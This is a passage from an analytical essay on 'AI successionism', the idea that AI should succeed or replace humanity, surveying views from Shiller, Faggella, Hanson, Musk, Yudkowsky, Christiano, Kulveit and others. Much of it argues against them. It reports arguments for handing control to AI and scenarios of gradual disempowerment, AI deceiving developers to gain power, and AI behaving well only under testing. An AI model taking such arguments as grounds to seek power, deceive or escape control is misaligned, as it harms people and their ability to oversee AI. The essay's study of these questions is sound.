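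Patel raised a similar difficulty about kinship, pointing out that the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad, and that humans should not feel entitled to control the future because they were here first. This is a reason to be open to change, but not to this particular change. Patel compared it to signing up for a revolution in tsarist Russia without asking which one. Patel suggested that people should give AI sound values, as parents do for their children, without planning its whole life. Sutton liked the idea of teaching general principles, though he had asked whether there are any values that everyone shares. He added that change should be voluntary, but it is hard to see how anyone could refuse an inevitable change.

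### Would a better successor have a right to replace us?

The philosopher Derek Shiller needs neither a forecast nor a claim about descent. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, and its argument is roughly this:

1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
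2. We will plausibly be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits we choose.
3. Such creatures could have much better lives than humans do.
4. They could use the resources that humans would otherwise use.
5. So we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

Suppose the Earth can support either 10 billion people, whose lives have a value of 5 each, or 20 billion artificial creatures, whose lives have a value of 8 each. With these invented numbers, the total value is 50 billion for people and 160 billion for the creatures. The creatures could replace people without anyone dying early if people stopped having children, though many would consider that a great loss.

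Some philosophers reject this kind of sum. In the 1970s Jan Narveson argued that we have a moral duty to make people happy, not to create more happy people. On his view, no one loses anything if the artificial creatures never exist. The argument also depends on there being no room for both humans and the artificial creatures. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so creatures that could live elsewhere in the solar system would gain very little from our extinction.

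Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would prefer it, rather than humanity, to decide the future. His two main criteria are that the successor is conscious and that it is capable of what he calls autopoiesis, meaning that it keeps remaking itself and finding new powers and new kinds of value. An AI that killed everyone and was not conscious would be a failure by his standards. He has called for international coordination so that companies don't race to build an unworthy successor.

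Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports how Faggella presented the idea at a symposium in New York. He described consciousness as a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that carries it now. If AI can carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? His argument is that only the flame matters and that AI might be the better torch. But one torch can light another without going out, so the analogy gives us a reason to build conscious AI, if that is possible, and no reason to let it replace humanity.

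Shapiro similarly objects that even if machines were morally purer and more capable than people, it would not follow that they should take over the cosmos. He also accuses Faggella of misanthropy, which seems less fair, because someone can value humanity without thinking it the best possible carrier of value.

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that he was pro-human, according to a Business Insider account quoted by Astral Codex Ten. The psychologist Richard Ryder had coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 for discrimination against animals merely because of their species. Applied to AI, the reasoning would be that a mind's material makes no moral difference, that digital minds could be as valuable as ours, and that preferring our own is therefore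 a prejudice.

Even if all of this is right, it shows only that digital minds would deserve equal consideration. Opponents of speciesism want people to stop mistreating pigs, but they don't want people to hand control to them. According to Vox, Page thought that we should let digital minds take over. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that they would run things better or that trying to stop them would be wrong. It is hard to tell which of these he had in mind, because we know about the quarrel from other people's accounts.

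### Hanson's descendants

The economist Robin Hanson responds to the comparison between AI and a rival species in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias. He argues that evolved things are reliably wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even very similar ones, and indulgent toward their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson considers future AIs our descendants rather than our coexisting rivals, so he thinks we should indulge them.

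Hanson says he means it literally when he calls AIs humanity's descendants. Critics had told him this was only a metaphor, since AIs have no DNA and do not belong to our species. He relies on the general theory of selection, in which some things tend to cause similar things that share this tendency, and so spread wherever they can. The later things are descendants of the earlier ones. DNA is one way this happens, and culture is another. Someone who picks up a habit from a neighbour is the neighbour's cultural descendant, and Hanson thinks culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years.

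He accepts that this definition lets in some odd cases. If you kick a pebble and it knocks a second pebble in the same direction, the second one is technically your descendant. But it shares very little with you, and friction soon ends the line. An avalanche lasts longer and also stops. A computer virus that can vary its copies might do better. A novel can lead other authors to write similar novels, although novels depend on people to reproduce. Hanson therefore asks which descendants most deserve indulgence, and names four considerations. He expects advanced AI to do very well on them, but each leaves room for doubt:

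| What makes a descendant worth indulging | In favour of AI | Against AI |
|---|---|---|
| It inherits many of our features | Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing | Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience instead of human data |
| It needs our support | People still supply its electricity, chips and repairs | An AI that could supply these itself would not need us |
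| It does little harm to our other descendants | It could help to cure their diseases | It could take land or income that they need |
| It is likely to reproduce and spread widely | Software is easy to copy and does not need air or food | Large models need chips that few factories can make |

The third row is the most important, because our other descendants include our children. Anyone who fears AI as a competitor thinks it will harm those children. Hanson's argument cannot remove that fear, because it depends on the assumption that AI will do them little or no harm.

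A reader of the essay objected that few evolutionary biologists would accept such a stretched meaning of "descendant". Hanson is free to define the word as he likes, and Raymond Douglas's account of chatbot personas relies on much the same general theory. The difficulty is that his two premises then seem to use the word differently. The evidence that evolved things indulge their descendants comes mostly from animals and their young, while AIs are descendants only in the wider sense. Biologists do have a rule for when such generosity should evolve, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964:

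rb > c

Here c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For a parent and child r is usually one half, so a gene for helping spreads if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. Nobody has measured r between a person and an AI, and it isn't clear how to do so.

Culture gives Hanson's rule some support, but not enough to make it robust. Hanson could point out that people indulge their cultural descendants too, as when teachers make sacrifices for their pupils and believers for their church. But churches and political movements also treat their own offshoots as heretics, and often hate them more than they hate complete outsiders.

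Descendants can also be rivals. A human baby takes some twenty years to become an adult who can compete with its parents, but an AI may compete with people in the prime of life from the day its developers release it. Under Hanson's rule, those people would then have to be both wary of the AI and indulgent towards it.

An evolved habit of indulgence can be misdirected. Reed warblers feed whatever begs in their nest, including a young cuckoo that has pushed out their own eggs. On Hanson's theory this is a mistake, because the cuckoo inherits nothing from the warbler. A person's affection for an AI wouldn't show that the AI is humanity's descendant, just as the warbler's readiness to feed the chick doesn't show that the chick is its own.

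Even if humans do have a general habit of indulging whatever descends from them, it is unclear why anyone should follow it. Evolution may explain why a father feeds his daughter, but he does it because she is hungry, not to spread his traits. People use contraception, which defeats the evolutionary purpose of sex, and few of them think this is irrational. Wariness of rivals also evolved, and Hanson does not think it settles how we should treat AI.

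He can reply that people who indulge their descendants will have more influence on the future than others. That gives people a reason to indulge their descendants if they want their traits to spread as far as possible, whatever carries them. Another reader doubted that many people want this. The reader wrote that people are attached to particular human beings and to humanity in general, and rarely care about descendants simply because they are descendants.

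### AI as the mother

Family comparisons can make AI the parent rather than the child. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that AI should relate to us as a mother does to her baby. He said a baby's control over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He advised building AI with something like maternal instincts, so that it would still care about people even once it was much cleverer than them. He admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

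Comparing AI to our mother instead of our child reverses the duties: we no longer owe AI a good start in life, and perhaps our place in the world, but it owes us care, and we need not make way for anyone. AI still ends up as the more powerful party in both comparisons. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where they live. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to Hinton's proposal for a similar reason, saying that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

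Mothers care for their babies because evolution gave them hormones and instincts that make a crying baby very hard to ignore. In Hanson's account, however, humans are AI's ancestors, which puts us in the parent's position. Selection strongly favours care for the young, but it favours care for the old much less, because they will have no more offspring. Few animals look after their aged parents. An AI that cared for us as a mother does would therefore need to get this motive from its developers. It would also have to keep the motive indefinitely, because in this comparison humanity, unlike a baby, never grows up.

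### Who holds successionist views

Vox reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium in September 2025, and says that successionism is not a fringe view. One researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he would be "okay with it" if humans did not survive. He reasoned that AIs learn from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This uses a claim about descent as consolation for extinction, but a library would preserve the text just as well.

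Vox also counts Guillaume Verdon among the successionists. In 2022 Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. He describes it as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Such a drive, if it exists, would not make its results good, just as the universe's tendency towards burnt-out stars gives us no reason to help stars burn out.

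The number of successionists depends on how the term is defined. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres applies it only to people who want autonomous AI to displace us. Many others in Silicon Valley want to merge with machines or upload their own minds, and some of them strongly object to being displaced. Torres considers both outcomes a form of human extinction, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and in their way. The guests at the symposium were similarly divided.

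Estimates of how many people hold successionist views are mostly impressions. Shapiro calls the successionists a "growing, but still small, chorus", and Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), describes their ideologies as less common than other ways of coping with the risks of AI. In 2023 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, recalled that over 5 per cent of the AI professionals with whom he had discussed human extinction thought it would be morally acceptable for AI to cause it, and that about another 5 per cent thought it would be good. His figures are from memory, and the people who discuss extinction with him are not a random sample.

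Kulveit's essay also offers an explanation of why people hold this view. It is painful to believe that AI is progressing rapidly and may end in disaster, and less painful if the disaster can be seen as a success. He therefore expects ideas that present our replacement that way to spread. This may well be true of some successionists, but whether a belief is comforting has no bearing on whether it is right, and the belief that the risk is low is comforting too.

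### Musk's biological bootloader

Elon Musk tweeted on 3 August 2014 (the date is from Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*) that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. A boot loader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts, then hands over control to it.

In early October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took him to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples everyone. The magazine asked xAI whether successionism was now company policy and got no immediate reply. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects similar reactions from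 Gary Marcus, who wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who said that Musk now claimed we were building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported more mildly that Musk had recast his old warning but still worried about safety.

Musk's post sounds like a welcome, since he used the word "success" for something he had once feared, but it does not say that humans should disappear. A bootloader normally stays on the computer because the machine needs it at the next restart, though it never regains control while the system is running. The operating system inherits nothing from the bootloader, so the metaphor fits the argument from descent poorly. One sentence is not enough to tell whether Musk expects people to join the machines in space.

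Ball connected the post with another of Musk's remarks from the same week. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, quotes Musk as saying that cruelty to "something that believes it is experiencing pain" is wrong. But giving AI moral status does not make it our successor. Most people think it is wrong to be cruel to dogs without regarding dogs as humanity's successors.

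In November, other heads of AI companies denied wanting a handover. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Being Against Handoverism* says Axios had reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* reports that he also distinguished between letting AI design cancer drugs and letting it govern. According to BOL News' *Anthropic chief rejects giving AI control over human lives*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer but leaving people without control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

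These objections apply to the moral claim, not to the forecast. Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but he thinks the companies know people don't want one and still have no workable plan for avoiding it. He considers every alternative to a handover worse, except not building superintelligent AI.

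## The case against accepting a successor

People object to an AI successor on at least five grounds: loyalty to humans, doubts about the successor's values, doubts about whether it would be conscious, the lack of public consent, and the slow loss of human influence over institutions. These objections are independent. Someone who has no special loyalty to humans and expects the successor to have good values may still object that it might not be conscious, or that the public never agreed to it.

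### Loyalty to humans

Vox reports that at his New York symposium, Dan Faggella urged people to stop tying their moral hopes to human chromosomes and "ask the cosmic questions". The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought there were no such questions. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006, he argued that nothing is important or unimportant to the universe, but that humans are important to humans. We send help to people in a burning building because they are human, and we can do so without believing that people matter more to the universe than beetles do.

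Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this preference speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replied that when racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" serves as a reason without any such support. He admitted that the preference could still be a prejudice. But he also asked why the properties the critics favor, such as self-awareness and rationality, should count instead. If they count because we value them, we value being human too. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again depends on what matters to the universe.

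Williams then imagined aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist in the name of humanity. The resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, which Williams thought was an ethical idea people already use all the time. He next supposed that the aliens decide things will never improve here until humans are gone. Collaborators who trust only principles that the aliens share might have to agree, because by their own standards any reluctance could be another selfish prejudice. Williams thought the only question left at this point was whose side you are on.

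Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right", as Grau (2016) recounts in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, a defence of Williams. Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could find our removal necessary, but he said we should accept the verdict if it were correct. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu made the comparison with racism more precise. He argued that species membership is an arbitrary matter of chromosomes or interbreeding. In his view, we would probably not mind much if we discovered that half the human population was made of silicon instead of carbon, so species cannot be what we care about. Grau replies that we would still regard the silicon people as human, because the everyday idea of a human being does not depend on biochemistry.

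This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it may help the successionists. If the everyday idea of a human could include people made of silicon, Robin Hanson could argue that it might one day include AIs that had grown up among us. Even if we should be loyal to our own kind, we still have to decide who belongs to it. Loyalty also needs some limit, and the philosopher Ned Hettinger asks in his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, which group loyalties are acceptable and why this one should need no justification. Williams knew that lies and violence often accompany group loyalty, but he did not say how to tell good loyalties from bad ones.

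In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander argues for resistance on different grounds. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and bets that even Larry Page would want humans to win. He writes that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. His argument rests on rights to life, liberty and property, which the aliens could understand as well as we do, so it justifies resisting a conquest without any claim that humans are special. It doesn't work against Derek Shiller's proposal, in which people could stop having children and nobody's rights need be violated. Someone who objects to that proposal needs either Williams's appeal to loyalty or one of the other objections.

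### What an arbitrary successor might value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the future to contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherit human values reliably and in detail. He writes that he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange successors whose pleasures he could not begin to share, but he thinks we will not get such a galaxy without that inheritance.

His reason is that human values have many parts, and losing just one can ruin the rest. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but does not care whether it really has. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

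Yudkowsky thinks several parts of human value combine as if they were multiplied rather than added. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 10 on novelty, enjoyment and contact with reality. A future that scores 10, 10 and 0 gets 20 out of 30 if we add the scores, but 0 if we multiply them. Losing one part of value could therefore make a future worthless, though he doesn't think every such loss would.

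Yudkowsky argues that endless repetition is pointless only by standards like ours, so a superintelligence would not necessarily see it as pointless. Almost any efficient agent will explore for a while in case it finds something better, but it will settle on the best option so far once further search is no longer worthwhile. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution gave us. People who hope for something better than humanity also need a standard of what is better, and he argues that the only copy of that standard is in human brains.

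Critics answer that curiosity and accurate beliefs are useful for nearly any goal, so even an AI with dull aims might have a rich intellectual life. Alexander accepts this for physics but doubts it for music, which he suspects is a by-product of how human brains happen to work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) raises a different objection. If a powerful agent whose values differ slightly from ours would make the future worthless by pursuing them hard enough, we should also fear almost any other person who gained such power, since humans' values differ slightly too. Yudkowsky can reply that humans have far more in common with each other than with an arbitrary AI, but nobody knows how much similarity would be enough to prevent that outcome.

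The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more hopeful answer in his 2018 post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He pointed out that a future full of AIs could be good because the AIs want what we want, or because they flourish on their own terms and we are glad for them. He considered the second possibility a potential plan B. If forced to guess, he would say it recovers about a quarter of the value we lose by building unaligned AI, but he thought further reflection could move this figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

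Christiano did not think we should welcome just any successor. He noted that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, and he traced this to comparing AIs to children. He thought comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing some equivalent of profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything. He found it easier to imagine handing over to AIs that had evolved in something like a simulated civilisation. They might face the same choice about beings like us, so there could be a kind of reciprocity.

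Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that people who expect a future shaped by such AIs to be nearly worthless often picture a stereotype, usually an AI that turns everything into paperclips. His evidence includes a poll he ran on Twitter, which is weak evidence. But he is right that "unaligned" covers everything from the paperclip maker to an AI that shares most of our values and disagrees with us about a few. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against the paperclip maker, but its strength against an AI that shares most of our values depends on whether the few missing values would spoil everything else.

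### A successor that feels nothing

If nobody in the successor's world were conscious, nothing there would matter to anyone. Alexander says this would feel like a loss, "maybe a total loss". He hopes that consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, so that anything clever enough to replace us will have it. But it may come with only a few kinds of processing, and the successor may not use any of them.

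As of 2026, there is still no accepted test for whether an AI system is conscious. In 2023, 19 researchers led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long drew up a list of 14 signs of consciousness from leading scientific theories. They found that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which some philosophers and biologists deny. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are poor evidence, because it has learned from text in which people describe their own feelings, and its developers influence how it talks about itself.

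Experiments on a model's internal workings avoid part of this problem. In 2025 the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey planted concepts in the internal activity of the company's models and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best of them detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests they have some unreliable access to their own states, but a machine could have such access without feeling anything. No one can currently show whether any AI system has experiences.

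Faggella can easily reply that he counts only a conscious AI as a worthy successor. The objection is more serious for the researcher at his symposium who was content for the human spirit to live on in AIs trained on human text. A successionist might also argue that it is unreasonable to require certainty that the AIs are conscious. In the invented example for Shiller's argument, people's lives were worth 50 billion in total and the artificial creatures' lives 160 billion. If the creatures' lives are worth nothing unless they are conscious, replacement has the higher expected value if the chance that they are conscious exceeds 50/160, or about 31 per cent.

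But by the same arithmetic, a successionist has a reason to wait. If the chance that the creatures are conscious is 50 per cent, replacing people now has an expected value of 80 billion. Waiting until we can tell, and replacing people only if the creatures are conscious, has an expected value of 105 billion (half of 160 billion plus half of 50 billion), minus whatever value is lost through the delay. The successionist's best answer is that we may never be able to tell, in which case waiting gains nothing.

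### Who decides and who pays

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who spoke at the symposium, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. According to Vox, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The reporter, Sigal Samuel, argues that value is "always value to someone" and that humans are valuable to humans. If so, a successor's achievements don't compensate the people it displaces. One biologist she met there wanted AI to control its own evolution and humanity's, and accepted that only a select group of people would survive.

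Teslo has a similar worry about benevolent AI rulers, and asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. She quotes a later essay in which Alexander considers a godlike AI that we are satisfied is fully aligned. He would rather ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit, choosing its own direction and ours. Teslo wonders how we could ever be sure enough of its benevolence. It is also unclear who "we" are, since a company's engineers might be satisfied long before anyone else was. She also objects that even if the AI were kind, people would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation.

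A successionist can reply that nobody voted for farming or the steam engine either, and that each generation changes the world for the next without asking. Forbidding a successor also imposes a choice on the people who want one. These are fair points, but people could correct much of the harm that steam engines brought, for example by passing factory laws, while a handover to a superintelligence might be impossible to reverse.

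A referendum might not be enough to justify handing power permanently to a successor. Voters already delegate important decisions to judges and central banks, but their representatives can take those powers back. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that we should not let people sell themselves into slavery, because the reason to respect their choices is their freedom, which they would be giving up. A permanent handover raises the same difficulty, and it would also bind people who voted against it or were not yet born. A trial period might meet the objection if people really could end it.

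### Losing influence without an enemy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their future without anyone deciding to hand it over, even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Of its two lead authors, Jan Kulveit also tried to explain the appeal of successionism, and Raymond Douglas also applied parasitology to chatbots. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought. This dependence has never been absent, so it is hard to notice how much it protects us.

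The argument begins with the economy. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money by doing work companies need. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. Employers must train each new worker but can copy an AI, and they pay taxes on wages that they do not pay on software. People who expect a machine to take over their occupation will also stop training for it, which speeds up the change.

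Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people get richer but have less influence. Suppose that people do all the spending in an economy of 100 units. The economy then grows to 1,000 units, with people spending 200 and AI systems, or companies run by AIs, spending 800. People have twice as much money, but their share of spending has fallen to a fifth. If everyone spends the same fraction of their money on land, and the amount of land is fixed, its price rises tenfold and people can afford only a fifth of the land they had before. The disempowerment becomes absolute when they can no longer afford enough land to feed themselves, even though the economy is booming.

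The argument about culture resembles the one about virulence. Ideas and customs have always needed human hosts, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs can write, spread and consume culture, an idea could harm people badly and still spread. An early example, which did little harm, is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their texts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. A milder possibility is that human culture flourishes but loses its influence. This has happened to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but live in states that others run.

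States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate and listen to them. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil need their citizens less and often give them less say. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect in many more countries. Rulers also know that soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not refuse. Laws that AIs draft and interpret could become so complicated that citizens need another AI to understand them.

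People might hope to use one of these systems to repair another. The most popular proposal is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this makes people dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence and strengthening democratic control, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

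Their argument is more persuasive about incentives than about outcomes. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Strong institutions might therefore last longer than the argument suggests, although Norway still depends on its people's work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for a tenth of their work, much of the mechanism would stop too.

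A successionist can answer that people can live well with less influence, as many pensioners do. If AIs have moral status, an economy that serves them isn't failing either, since it has only gained new members. This is a good reply if the AIs are worthy of their place. But in this scenario competition selects AIs for being cheap and effective, not for being conscious or good, so most of the economy might end up performing calculations that benefit no one. Faggella has as much reason to fear that outcome as anyone who opposes a successor.

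### Replacement by enhanced humans

Torres thinks that arguments about AI successors distract from a more common wish to replace humanity with improved versions of itself. Some people who hope to become "posthumans" hold a "replacement view", in which ordinary humans disappear. Others hold a "coexistence view", in which both kinds live side by side. Torres considers coexistence wholly implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

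Torres gives three examples. Sam Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for digitisation. Dario Amodei has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits, though he added that they carry risks. Yudkowsky once wondered aloud whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways", which Torres takes as a sign that Yudkowsky sees ethical reasons to get rid of humanity.

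None of the three seems to have answered the article publicly. Altman and Amodei have denied wanting to hand control to AI, but those denials don't cover their views on enhanced humans. *Value is Fragile* supports part of the charge against Yudkowsky, since its ideal future is full of beings quite unlike us. But it doesn't call for getting rid of anyone, and its main requirement is that those beings inherit human values.

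Torres is right that someone can reject an AI successor and still expect ordinary humans to disappear. The claim that coexistence is impossible is weaker, because enhanced people would have parents and friends who were not enhanced, and societies do not usually get rid of people who have stopped being useful. But those ties might fade over several generations. There is also no clear line between improving people and replacing them. Samuel notes that humans have always changed themselves, and that farming altered the shape of our jaws. She thinks humanists need to say which changes they want, instead of defending human nature as it is now.

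### Gentleness without surrender

Carlsmith's essays show that one can reject a successor without treating AI as an enemy. He writes about Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska, until one killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness but not his blindness to danger. He hopes people will meet AIs with curiosity and respect, since they may turn out to have moral status, and still refuse to let them take over. Hanson complains that people fear AIs for being different. Carlsmith replies that the AIs in question would also kill people or seize power, which we can object to in anyone, however closely related to us.

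The argument about successors often treats "descendant" and "adversary" as opposites, although they answer different questions. One is about where something comes from, and the other is about what it does:

| | Acts against us | Does not act against us |
|---|---|---|
| Descends from us | A prince who overthrows his father; an AI trained on human writing that deceives its developers to gain power | A daughter who takes over the farm and looks after her parents; an AI that learned our values and respects our choices |
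| Does not descend from us | An invading fleet from another star | Visitors from another star who are curious about us and go home |

Hanson may be right that AIs belong in the top row, but that doesn't settle which column they belong in. People who call AI an invader make the opposite mistake if they infer from its hostility that it inherited nothing from us, since the hostility might also come from us.

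*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely challenging to avoid both mistreating them and leaving them unaligned. Developers now test models in staged situations, alter their goals and switch them off, all of which would be wrong to do to a person. Looser control would be kinder to AI systems that merit moral consideration but more dangerous for us.

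Parents and rulers have faced a similar choice. Three sons of Henry II of England rebelled against him in 1173. He defeated them, kept his crown, and gave them castles and incomes. In 1189 one of them, Richard, joined the king of France against him and won.

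## AI as neither enemy nor heir

Some critics think that people who fear AI as an enemy and people who welcome it as an heir both make the mistake of picturing it as a being with its own character and future. These critics would drop such pictures or replace them with more ordinary ones, such as a technology, a library, a company or an escaped goat.

### Barnett's case against analogies

Matthew Barnett, who argued with Kokotajlo about smallpox, objected more generally in 2024 that people often use analogies as arguments about AI. He thinks that even those who mean only to illustrate a point leave listeners with a detailed model of how AI will behave, usually without giving any reason to believe it.

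Barnett took his examples from well-known people in the debate. Stuart Russell had said that building superintelligent AI was a little like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. The podcaster Rob Wiblin compared predicting future AI to working out how an octopus thinks by studying its ancestor, the sea snail. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described people raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that may be charming but could tear off their faces when it grows up.

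Barnett asked why AI should be compared to a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-treated young animal can turn on its owner, but not that AI is likely to do so, and the retriever is just as good an example of an animal that grows up friendly. He made a similar point about Nate Soares's comparison of AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving offspring but produced people who mostly care about other things. Barnett asked why nobody compares training to what a person learns in a lifetime. He cited Quintin Pope's argument that ancient and modern humans are like two systems trained separately in different environments, so they can't show what happens when people train one system in one environment and use it in another.

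Barnett allows analogies that explain an idea or describe how someone feels about it. He also allows them as evidence if the speaker collects all the relevant cases, including the unwelcome ones, and counts how often the feared outcome happened.

Such a count is difficult because the right percentage depends on whether training an AI is more like catching a wild animal or breeding a tame one. One commenter replied that the retriever was the selective example, since people have domesticated very few species. Jared Diamond counted 148 large wild mammals that were candidates for domestication, of which people had domesticated only 14, or about 9 per cent, before the twentieth century. Barnett answered that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas training selects AI systems for it. In a selective breeding experiment that Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959, researchers bred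 only the tamest foxes, and within a few decades most of the pups sought human company as dogs do. Anyone who already knew which kind of animal AI training resembles would have little need for the animal evidence. Even the fox experiment could mislead, because an AI might learn to behave well only during tests.

### What people mean by "alien"

Barnett expects AI systems to develop within our society. He expects them to learn from human writing, share many of our concepts and do jobs that people designed for them, while people inspect them and choose which ones to keep. He finds it odd that readers object more to comparing AI with domestic animals than to comparing it with aliens, since nobody has met an alien.

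One commenter replied that "alien" only means "we have no idea what this will do". People can easily imagine friendly, hostile and uninterested aliens, so the commenter thought the word was unlikely to give anyone a specific false idea of AI. The commenter considered it riskier to compare future AI to today's chatbots, because people would assume that whatever has kept chatbots fairly safe will go on working. Barnett answered that "alien" suggests quite specific things to him, including a separate evolutionary history, no shared culture and a Hollywood species bent on extermination.

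Barnett seems to be right about how people use the word "alien". Hinton's aliens, for example, came in an invasion fleet. A speaker who means only that AI is unpredictable can say so, but unpredictability doesn't make harm likely either. The same commenter added that wrongly expecting a catastrophe is the less serious mistake, since it mainly delays the benefits of AI, while wrongly expecting none could kill everyone. That argument for caution doesn't depend on comparing AI to aliens.

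Another commenter agreed with nearly all of Barnett's description of AI but still called it alien. He rejected only the claim that engineers determine how AI behaves, arguing that they don't yet understand the systems well enough. The two descriptions are compatible if one is about an AI's knowledge and the other is about its goals.

Several readers also pointed out that Barnett used analogies himself. One complained that describing AIs as "born" into society and "socially integrated" would make readers think of well-raised children without noticing why. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument. Someone else said that his AIs could as easily be compared to immigrants, who take jobs and change society. Yuval Noah Harari later made that comparison seriously. Others doubted that anyone could reason about machines that don't exist yet without starting from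 something that does. Extrapolating from current AI also assumes that future AI will resemble it.

One commenter would judge an analogy by whether the particular point it makes holds, not by its source. His physics textbook compared electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and the fact that fields aren't made of string is no reason to reject the comparison. Another suggestion from the same discussion was to offer two rival analogies each time and explain why AI is closer to one of them. If Cotra had also mentioned the retriever, she would have had to explain what makes AI more like the chimpanzee.

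### AI as normal technology

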